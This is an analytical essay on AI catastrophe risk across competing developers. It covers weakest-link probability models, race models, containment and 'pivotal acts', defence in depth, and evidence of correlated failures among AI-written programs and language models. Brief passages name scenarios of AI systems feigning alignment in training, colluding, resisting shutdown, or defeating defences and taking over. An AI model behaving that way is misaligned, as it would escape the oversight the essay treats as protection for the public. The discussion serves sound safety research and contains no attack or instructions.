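# The least careful AI developer and the case against tolerating weaker safety methods

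## What does it mean that the least careful AI developer sets the risk, and when is it true?

Suppose the families on a low-lying island protect it with a sea wall, and each family builds the stretch in front of its own land. When the sea rises, water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone's fields. If one family's stretch is one metre high, a neighbour gains no protection by raising theirs from three metres to five. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) described the general case in *From weakest-link to best-shot* as a weakest-link rule, under which the protection everyone enjoys equals the smallest amount that any one member provides.

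Some researchers think the development of advanced AI has a weakest-link structure, in which the result for everyone depends on the least protected member. Several companies are building increasingly capable AI systems at the same time. If a failure at any one of them could be a catastrophe for the whole world, good practice at the others is not enough to prevent one. The training organisation AI Safety Fundamentals writes in an introduction to AI governance that a catastrophe may not require most decision makers to choose badly, because a minority may be enough, perhaps even a single actor with good intentions.

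The first claim is that the least careful developer sets the total risk. The second is about policy. Some researchers want developers to rely on different safety methods, so that one hidden flaw does not defeat them all. The worry is that their approval of variety gives the least careful developer a respectable way to present a weak practice as merely a different one and keep it without challenge. How much this would matter depends on the first claim. Letting one developer keep a weak practice would add little risk if total risk followed average practice, but it could undo nearly all the safety gained by the other developers' care if total risk follows the worst practice.

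### Safety methods and safety frameworks

A safety method is any technique or procedure meant to make a catastrophe less likely. Examples include training models to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, monitoring models when they work unattended, and protecting the files that contain them from theft. Methodological diversity means that different developers rely on different safety methods, whether by choice or because of a policy. One company might rely mainly on examining a model's internal activity, and another on restricting what the model can reach. This difference alone does not make one company safer than the other, because different methods can protect the public equally well. Developers who use the same method can also differ greatly in how diligently they apply it.

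A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what protections it will apply. The AI company Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and adds that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

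The least careful developer is the one whose systems are most likely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its stated policy. A safety framework records what a company intends, and a developer with a strict one can still run a high risk. A developer without a framework may run a low risk because its systems are too weak to do much harm. This usage differs a little from ordinary speech, where "careless" describes conduct, and the difference becomes important when the argument turns to capability.

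### What the probabilities allow

Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i's systems cause a catastrophe within some fixed period, supposing that nobody else causes one first. Assume for the moment that the failures are independent, so that a flaw at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every developer avoids a catastrophe is then the product of their separate chances of avoiding one, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

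P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Economists who model AI competition use versions of this rule. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) multiplies the developers' chances of not causing a disaster and calls the product aggregate safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses hazards, where a hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe arrives if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time and across companies, and a total hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Adding hazards in the exponent is equivalent to multiplying the chances of survival.

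Independence is a strong assumption for an industry whose members copy each other's techniques and hire each other's staff. Without it, the formula no longer gives P, but P must still lie within limits called the Fréchet bounds. P is at least the largest single pᵢ, because at least one developer fails whenever the worst one does. P is at most the sum of all the pᵢ, or 1 if the sum is greater, because adding the chances counts overlapping cases more than once. P equals the lower bound if the other developers fail only in circumstances in which the worst one also fails, and it equals the sum if no two would ever fail in the same circumstances. Failures that share a cause tend to happen together, and this correlation pulls P below the independent figure and towards the largest pᵢ.

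"The weakest link sets the risk" is thus true in the sense that the least careful developer sets a minimum for the total risk. Careful developers can't bring the total below that minimum by making their own systems safer. The total may still be well above it, depending on how much risk the other developers add.

Suppose the five developers in one group carry risks of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 15%, while the five in another group carry 3% each.

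| | One developer at 15%, four at 1% or less | Five developers at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk if failures are independent | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Lowest possible total (largest single risk) | 15% | 3% |
| Highest possible total (sum of the risks) | 16.7% | 15% |
| Total after halving the largest risk, or any one of the equal risks | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| Total after halving the other four | 15.7% | 8.7% |

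The totals in the top row are close, but the two industries need quite different remedies. In the unequal one, four companies could double their protection and lower the total by less than one percentage point, while the same improvement at the fifth would lower it by more than seven. The weakest-link description fits that industry well, but it doesn't fit the one with five equal developers. A regulator who halved the risk from one of those five would lower the total by little over a point, and most of the danger would remain spread over the other four.

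Even in the unequal industry, the comparison with a sea wall is imperfect. Raising a section that is already higher than its neighbours adds no protection, whereas removing a percentage point of risk from any developer lowers the total. If the developers' risks are independent, taking one point off the 15% developer lowers the total by 0.98 points. Taking one point off a 1% developer, which eliminates its risk, lowers the total by 0.84 points. The least careful developer dominates because it has so many more points to remove.

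For the least careful developer to set the risk, its risk also has to exceed that of all the others combined. Fifty developers at 0.5% each would produce a total risk of 22%, more than the one company at 15%, even though each of them is thirty times safer. The weakest-link description suits an industry with few capable developers and one clear outlier, and it becomes less accurate as the number of capable developers grows.

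Gan's own scenario shows that a plausible industry can be far from a weakest link. Three identical companies race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and together they run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. If the risk is split evenly, each company alone has about a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one company removed its own risk completely and the other two changed nothing, the total would still be 60%. In the scenario, when one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule on speed, which brings the risk down to 6%.

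Nobody has measured pᵢ for any real company. Outside reviewers grade developers on their safety practices, and the grades differ, but they don't measure probability, so a developer with twice the score does not necessarily have half the risk. Whether the real industry looks more like the left or the right column of the table is still a matter of judgement.

### Could a careless developer build anything dangerous?

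The 15% in the example could come from multiplying a 50% chance that the developer builds a system capable of a catastrophe, a 40% chance that such a system goes badly wrong in its hands, and a 75% chance that nobody stops it in time. Carelessness in the everyday sense affects only the 40%. The least careful developer therefore sets the risk only if its systems are also capable enough, other developers' systems cannot contain them, and nobody can undo a single failure.

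Sceptics most readily doubt that the least careful developer could build a dangerous system. Building a leading AI system takes scarce engineers, vast computing resources and discipline, and a company that cannot run a decent safety test may not manage the rest either. If so, reckless companies would also tend to be incompetent, which would make them the least likely to have a dangerous system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will bring about human extinction. On their book's companion website, they answer the question *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* with "Not in general", because cutting corners is often a way to compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Managers at Boeing knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes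 killed 346 people. Both companies were and still are among the largest in their industries. Yudkowsky and Soares's example from AI is from July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense while the most advanced version of its chatbot, Grok, was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

These cases show that a reckless company can still be competent. They are weaker evidence that recklessness and competence tend to go together. Volkswagen and Boeing come to mind because they are large, while reckless firms that went bankrupt early are easily overlooked. Both companies had also reached the top of their industries long before the misconduct, so their histories help little in judging whether a careless newcomer could do the same. The xAI case is more relevant, though releasing an offensive chatbot is a different failing from protecting poorly against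 a catastrophe.

However, the claim doesn't depend on a general tendency. It needs only one developer that is both careless and capable. If the chance that the careless developer builds a dangerous system falls from 50% to 10%, its risk falls from 15% to 3% and the total falls to 4.6%. This is a great improvement, but the careless developer is still the largest source of risk in the industry. It has to be extremely incompetent before another developer becomes the largest source. An amateur developer that would mishandle a dangerous system nine times in ten, but has a 1% chance of ever building one, carries a risk of about 0.7%. The developer whose risk is 1% would then be the "least careful" in the sense that matters for the total, even though nobody watching its staff work would call them reckless.

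Incompetence may also only delay the danger. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, guessed that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. A leader that builds only weak, harmless systems does not prevent a laggard from building a strong one six months later. An introduction from AI Safety Fundamentals reports that about a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, researchers at Huawei released one of comparable size, and within roughly another half year about six developers had such models. The introduction acknowledges that size is an imperfect proxy for ability, since some researchers judged the Chinese models of the time to be significantly worse. This is good evidence that followers can soon match the size of a leader's models,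 but weaker evidence that they can match their ability.

The companion website also says that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, without causing a catastrophe, and that the more cautious companies are reckless too. This view is hard to reconcile with the weakest-link claim. If three developers have a 90%, 90% and 99% chance of causing a catastrophe, the formula gives a total risk of 99.99%, and raising the worst developer to the standard of the others lowers it only to 99.9%. Differences in care between companies hardly matter if even the best practice is nearly sure to fail, so the weakest-link claim is important only for people who believe that careful developers can make their own systems reasonably safe.

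### Could the world recover from one failure?

The formula counts the chance of at least one catastrophe because it treats the first one as final. Yudkowsky rests much of his pessimism on the same premise. In his view, researchers must make an AI system reliably pursue what its builders intend, a task called alignment, on the first critical try, because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone. Engineers can ordinarily learn from earlier attempts, but under his premise nobody would survive the worst developer's first serious mistake to learn from it.

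If people can survive a failure, the harm depends on the number and size of the failures. The expected number is the sum of the pᵢ, which is 0.167 in the unequal example, and the careless developer still accounts for 90% of it. But after an accident, governments and other developers can shut the company down or force it to adopt a method that works elsewhere, and every pᵢ may be lower than before. This is largely why weak links in aviation or medicine do great harm without setting the long-run level of risk.

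Some people take comfort in the idea that careless developers will have their accidents early, with systems too weak to defeat humanity. This makes some statistical sense. When many actors misjudge whether they are ready, the first to move is likely to have the worst judgement, so the first disaster may well be a clumsy one. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to the same book, argues in reply that a disaster mild enough to serve as a warning would almost necessarily come from a much duller AI, and that superintelligences give no warning shots. This follows if a superintelligence is by definition an opponent that humanity cannot beat, but it does not settle whether a moderate disaster would frighten governments into restraining the careless developer before it built anything stronger.

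For companies, the least careful developer can set the risk even when the potential disaster falls short of extinction. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that a standard model of AI competition also covers a disaster from which society eventually recovers, such as widespread damage to critical infrastructure, provided that it wipes out every company's gains equally. A total ban on the technology after the disaster might have that effect, so a careful developer could lose everything because of a rival's accident. For the public, extinction is far worse than a recoverable disaster, and anyone arguing that the least careful developer sets the risk should specify which outcome they mean.

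### Could other developers' systems contain it?

The remaining condition is that nobody can stop the careless developer's system once it goes wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that well-directed AI will probably be among the strongest defences against AI that others have built carelessly. He also rejects the idea that AI development is a dice throw with fixed odds, and holds that the odds depend on what developers and societies choose to do. Building a good defence would be one of those choices. In the island example, it would be a second wall that the careful families build inland of their neighbour's low stretch.

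Containment reduces risk by lowering the chance that nobody stops the system in time. If careful developers could bring that chance down from 75% to 10%, the careless developer's risk would drop from 15% to 2% and the total from 16.4% to 3.7%, without any change at the careless company. The rule that good practice elsewhere cannot lower the floor would then no longer hold, because the careful developers' work would reduce another developer's pᵢ as well as their own.

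Perfect containment reverses the weakest-link structure. If one sound system is always enough to neutralise the unsound ones, a catastrophe requires all five developers to fail together, and the chance of that can be no greater than the smallest of their separate risks. If the five figures in the unequal example are chances of failure before any defence, the total risk is at least 15% when one failure is enough and at most 0.1% when all five must fail.

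The main disagreement is over how close the world is to that limit, and Amodei doesn't estimate how many failures a defence would catch. He also leads a company whose founding strategy was to reduce the industry's risk by building powerful AI carefully, so he has reason to find the idea attractive. For defence to work, the defenders' systems must be about as capable as the one they face and already be at work in the places it would attack, and defence must not be much harder than attack. AI Safety Fundamentals adds that there may be a long delay between when someone can build powerful AI and when someone can build it safely, and that safe AI can make the world more resilient only after that delay. Defences might therefore be ready for a careless developer that lags behind, but they would not be ready for one that leads.

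Yudkowsky agrees that the builders of a safe system have to do something about everybody else, but he sets the bar far higher. He thinks they would need a "pivotal act", one large enough to prevent everyone else from building a lethal AI. His example, which he calls a mild overestimate and does not recommend, is destroying all the specialised chips on which AI runs. Any AI capable of such an act, he argues, would be dangerous to operate. If he is right, containment is not an easy addition to careful development. His conclusion assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way past any ordinary defence, which Amodei plainly does not believe. Experience with AI systems so far cannot settle the question, since none of them has been intelligent enough to test it.

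### When only the winner's care counts

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, only the winner's precautions directly affect the risk, even if another team is less careful. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

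The losers still affect the risk because competition from them pushes the winner to cut safety. In the version where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose one fifth and run an 80% risk. All the teams are equally careful in this version, and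 the 80% is the chance that the single winner fails. If each of the five could independently cause a disaster at that level of care, the total risk would be 99.97%.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks and stronger teams take more precautions. The most capable team always wins, so the winner is also the most careful. The least careful teams lose the race and therefore do no harm. Yet with five teams and the same settings, the risk of disaster is 83%, slightly higher than before, because competition lowers even the winner's safety to one sixth on average.

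Jensen and colleagues compare the two rules. In their base case, every developer carries an independent risk. In their alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the total risk is an average of the developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. For the five unequal developers, the alternative gives 3.3% if all are equally likely to win, and 7.7% if the careless one wins half the time and the others share the rest equally. Because an average can't exceed its largest member, the total risk under this rule is at most the least careful developer's 15%, whereas it was at least 15% when every developer could cause a catastrophe.

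A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also traces the danger to the leading firm, but in a different way. Two firms choose how fast to develop while a shared safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or public preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm's technology passes the threshold, and the hazard depends on how far past it that firm has gone. The firm behind adds nothing to the risk as long as it stays behind. Because both firms face the same threshold, each can be careful only by holding back, and the risk comes from whichever firm is ahead, even if its staff are more conscientious. The model doesn't include differences in safety method, which limits its use for judging whether such differences are harmful, but it is a useful corrective to the assumption that the danger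 comes from firms that are behind.

Whether every developer's care matters or only the winner's depends on what happens after one of them succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues assume the race ends with the first powerful AI. By their definition, a team that skimps on precautions and builds a disastrous AI first has still won, and if the first AI is safe, no second race follows. So far, however, AI companies have kept releasing models alongside their rivals, and no company's success has forced the others out. For only the winner's care to matter, the first safe and powerful system would have to change this, either through something like Yudkowsky's pivotal act or through a defence as strong as the one Amodei hopes for. Otherwise, other companies would go on to build powerful systems too, each with its own chance of failure.

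## Can a variety of safety methods be worth accepting a weaker one?

If every developer relied on the same safety method, a hidden flaw could leave no sound system to help contain the damage. Farmers who plant a single crop face a similar danger, because one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against relying on this analogy. They mainly studied companies that all rank job applicants with the same algorithm, and concluded that uniformity there does less harm than its critics suppose. In AI safety, the best argument for variety comes from the engineering of dangerous equipment, and it can justify using a method that is weak on its own.

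### Layers around a single system

Engineers use defence in depth to protect a nuclear power station, combining reliable equipment, instruments that detect trouble and emergency procedures so that people come to harm only if all of these fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the idea with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent and a catastrophe requires all ten, its probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A single technique that was a tenth as likely to fail would leave a risk of 1%. But if the ten techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%, and the developer would be safer with the single better technique.

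A weaker safety method can be more useful than a stronger one if it fails in different circumstances from the methods already in use. Suppose a developer's main method has a 3% chance of failing. Adding a second method that also has a 3% chance of failing, and fails in the same circumstances, leaves the risk that both fail at 3%. Adding one that fails 10% of the time, but independently of the first, cuts that risk to 0.3%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in unusual circumstances over techniques that fail less often but in the same circumstances as the rest. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers could switch to them if, for example, AI systems began to resist shutdown.

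To see how much real depth the field has, they checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique may fail. The conditions are that developers refuse to use a technique because it is expensive or reduces performance; that AI abilities grow very far or very suddenly; that models learn early in training to feign good behaviour; that AI systems collude; that training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally; that judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it; and that a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

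| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely | 5 of 7 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 of 7 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 of 7 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 of 7, and 1 unclear |
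| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 of 7 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 of 7 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 of 7, and 2 unclear |

Developers can easily add human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation to their existing training. But the same five conditions threaten all three techniques, so combining them gives much less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous behaviour in new situations. That condition threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI. But Scientist AI would probably produce much less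 capable systems for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong incentive to avoid it.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings are their own judgements. In their table, for example, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, although they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques may also fail under the same condition with very different probabilities, which the ratings do not capture. The broad pattern is still plausible, because the three techniques with nearly identical weaknesses all adjust a model in the same way, late in the same training process.

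### Why separate developers are not backup layers

The argument so far concerns layers around one system, which stays safe as long as one layer holds. It does not carry over directly to separate developers, because a sound method at one company does not protect another company's system. If any single failure can be a catastrophe, each additional method adds another way for things to go wrong.

Suppose five developers all use the same safety method, and there is a 3% chance that it has a flaw serious enough to make their systems fail. The chance that at least one developer fails is then 3%, but if one fails, all five do. Now suppose each developer uses a different method, each with an independent 3% chance of such a flaw. The chance that all five fail drops to 0.03⁵, or about 2 in 100 million, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%, nearly five times as high as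 with a shared method.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the world can recover from a failure at one company. Let c be the chance that one developer's failure is irrecoverable while the others remain sound. In the remaining cases, the sound systems contain the damage, or people repair it. Assume also that a joint failure is always irrecoverable. With the shared method, the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe is 3%. With five separate methods it is about c × 14.1%, so variety wins if

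c < 3 / 14.1 ≈ 21%.

If one of the five developers uses a weaker method, with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − 0.97⁴ × 0.90, or 20.3%. Variety is then better only if c is below 3 / 20.3, or about 15%.

| | Any failure | All five fail | Irrecoverable if c = 10% | Irrecoverable if c = 18% | Irrecoverable if c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared method at 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
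| Five separate methods at 3% | 14.1% | 2 in 100 million | 1.4% | 2.5% | 14.1% |
| Four separate methods at 3%, one at 10% | 20.3% | 8 in 100 million | 2.0% | 3.7% | 20.3% |

If c is 10%, an industry with five different methods is safer than a uniform one, even if one of the five is weak. If c is 18%, variety is still worthwhile, but only without the weak method. If c is 100%, any breach floods the whole island, and a uniform industry is much safer. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody would survive a first serious failure should put c close to 100%, whereas Amodei's hope that well-directed AI can defend against the careless kind implies a much lower figure. We have no measurement of c that would settle the disagreement.

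At every value of c above zero, the industry would be safer still if the fifth developer replaced its weak method with a 3% method that differs just as much from the common one. The benefit comes entirely from the difference between the methods. Variety is therefore a reason to accept a weaker method only when no available alternative is as good as the common one.

The threshold also falls as the number of developers grows. When each risk is small, n independent methods produce about n times as many failures as one shared method, so variety is safer only if each failure is less than about 1/n as likely to be irrecoverable as a failure of the shared method. With ten developers, each with a 3% risk of failure, c must be below 11%.

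### What the break-even leaves out

Several of the simplifications make variety look better than it should. If the world could survive half of all joint failures, the 21% threshold would fall to about 11%. A shared flaw also may not cause every company to fail at once. If the first failure does survivable damage, the other four companies can stop and repair the method before it fails them too. They could not do this if they learned nothing about their own methods from the first company's failure.

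A shared method may also be a better one, because engineers at five companies look for its flaws. If this cut its risk from 3% to 1%, the threshold would fall to 7%. Hedden and Raghavan, who argue for variety, also make their case conditional on quality. They find that several different algorithms use information better than one, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. They add that faults such as discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when everyone's decisions come from one algorithm.

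One simplification, by contrast, overstates how much risk variety adds. Developers who share a method can still make separate mistakes in applying it, so the chance of at least one failure in a uniform industry would be more than 3%, and the threshold would be higher.

The calculation also assumes that all five developers use different methods, but when one company asks for an exception, a regulator has to decide only whether that company may differ. Suppose four companies keep the shared method, with its 3% risk, and the fifth uses its own method with a 10% risk. If a simultaneous failure at the other four is already irrecoverable, the exception cannot help, because their 3% risk remains and the fifth company adds its own. The exception reduces the danger only if the fifth company's system could rescue the world after all the others had failed, and few people would choose the least careful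 company for that role. If its system would succeed half the time, the exception is worth granting when c is below about 14%. If its method instead had a 3% risk, the exception would be worth granting at any c below 50%.

The 10% method would be more useful as a second layer at every company. If all five developers combined it with the shared 3% method, and the two failed independently, the total risk would be 0.3%, compared with 3% for the shared method alone. Hedden and Raghavan reach a comparable result for algorithms. They find that a single algorithm combining all the varied ones can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better, though they doubt it would be practical. The same doubt applies to safety methods. Developers can readily combine representation engineering with human or AI feedback, but Dung and Mai point out that debate and iterated amplification assume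 that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while Scientist AI needs a different design from the start. If a company cannot add a method to its existing system, somebody has to build a different system to try it.

### Learning which methods work

A separate argument for variety is that somebody needs to try such a method. If everyone uses the method that looks best today, nobody finds out whether another is better. Hedden and Raghavan describe the same problem in hiring, where a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over kinds that employers know less about, though some of the unfamiliar candidates might be excellent.

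The gain from trying different methods could be large because it lasts. At c = 18%, the industry with one weak method runs a 3.7% risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, 0.7 points more than the uniform industry. If developers found a method with a 1% risk and all adopted it, the risk in each later period of the same length would be two points lower than the uniform industry's, so one such period would more than offset the extra 0.7 points. By this reasoning, even a method that looks worse today may deserve a trial, because its real risk is uncertain and could be lower than anyone expected.

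It is hard to find out which method has the 1% risk. A developer whose method has a 3% chance of failing gets through the period without a catastrophe 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a method with a 10% chance. A clean record is only 1.08 times as likely under the better method, so it is almost no evidence of which method is safer. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails less than 3% of the time, its users would need about a hundred independent trials without a failure. They could easily run that many on a spam filter, but nobody can do so when each failure might be a catastrophe.

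Aircraft software engineers have already faced this limit. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates such software needs. They also argued that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at that level of reliability. Both objections apply to the learning argument, because a regulator weighing variety needs to know how often each method fails and how often the methods fail together.

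Developers can learn a lot from small failures. If a model gives dangerous instructions to one user in a thousand, a company can count the cases, try another method and count again. Counting helps less in the conditions that make alignment hardest. A bad method may produce a model that feigns good behaviour during training, or behaves well only in familiar situations, and this model may pass the same tests as one trained with a good method. The difference would appear only in circumstances that the developers could not reproduce safely.

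Learning also requires the experimenter to report what went wrong and to abandon a method that does badly. A careless company that hides its failures, or keeps its method whatever happens, exposes everyone else to the risk of an experiment without letting them benefit from what it could teach.

### Do different developers fail independently?

The break-even also assumed that different methods have unrelated flaws. Some software engineers once made a similar assumption about programs. They proposed having several teams write the same critical program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer, because they expected separate teams would seldom make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

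Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Individually, the versions were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such tests, given their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight of the 27 versions failed.

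Students at different universities still made some of the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded that the usual theory may overstate the reliability of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless, and they warned that a result from one small program might not extend to others. Some advocates of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

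Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

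Programs from different agent systems often failed together. In 158 pairs of programs from different systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs calculated the circle passing through all three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different one.

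Variety still improved reliability. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide each answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This improvement depends on the vote, because two correct programs can overrule a mistaken one, just as one layer of protection can make up for another. Competing AI companies can't overrule each other's systems this way. The experiment therefore supports combining different methods inside one company more directly than it supports letting each company choose its own.

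A larger study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, suggests that the problem extends beyond one missile program. Twelve models, many of them small or fairly old, wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages. In 66% of pairs, the programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, the figure was 72%. This is bad for safety because a backup matters most in unusual conditions. Asking a model to be unconventional barely changed the overlap, but switching to another model reduced it.

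When five programs voted, average reliability rose from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had been independent. Groups of five from the same model got only 24% of their potential gain. Yet these groups were more reliable, at 94%, probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening and so supplied more of the same-model groups. In this comparison, greater variety did not make up for weaker members.

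Language models show the same tendency when they answer test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. If that pattern extends to safety, the most capable developers may have the least variety between them.

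In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (September 2026) compared 38 models, or 703 pairs, using a stricter baseline that allows for tempting wrong answers. To estimate how differently two models produce text, they ran the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts through a file compressor. Answers that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common. They then scored how far the models' mistakes agreed on ten other sets of questions, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The score fell by about half, from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, which still shared more mistakes than chance would explain. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in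 meaning.

None of these experiments measured catastrophic failures or the safety methods of whole companies. They bear most closely on methods in which one model monitors or rates another, because there a shared blind spot is itself a safety flaw. For other methods the comparison is looser, but the likely causes are familiar ones. Developers train on much of the same public text and face the same hard problems. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that separate ownership is therefore weak evidence of independence, and that people should measure how often two systems fail together. For two methods with average failure rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is

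p₁p₂ + Cov,

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the circumstances that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Two companies can work entirely apart and still have a positive covariance. It can also be negative if engineers deliberately choose methods that cover each other's weak spots, which would be ideal for layers around one system. Among separate developers, it would raise the chance that somebody fails.

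The experiments point to positive covariance, which changes the break-even. Suppose conditions are easy 90% of the time, when no method fails, and hard 10% of the time, when each of the five methods independently has a 30% chance of failing. Each developer's overall risk is still 3%, but any two fail together 0.9% of the time, ten times as often as if their failures were always independent. The chance that all five fail rises from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 4,000, while the chance that at least one fails falls from 14.1% to 8.3%.

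If only a failure of all five is sure to be irrecoverable, this correlation makes variety more attractive, and the threshold for c rises from 21% to about 36%. But the remaining companies may be unable to contain even two simultaneous failures. In this example, two or more developers fail together 4.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their failures were independent. The shared method has a risk of only 3%, so if two simultaneous failures can't be contained, it would be safer than variety even if the world could recover from every failure confined to one company.

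## What does the economics of weakest-link public goods predict?

The calculations so far took each developer's risk as fixed. But a developer chooses how much to spend on safety, and its choice may depend on what it expects the others to do. On the island, a family whose neighbour builds a low flood barrier has little reason to build a high one. Economists treat this as a public goods problem. Public goods are benefits that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide them, such as flood protection or the absence of an AI catastrophe.

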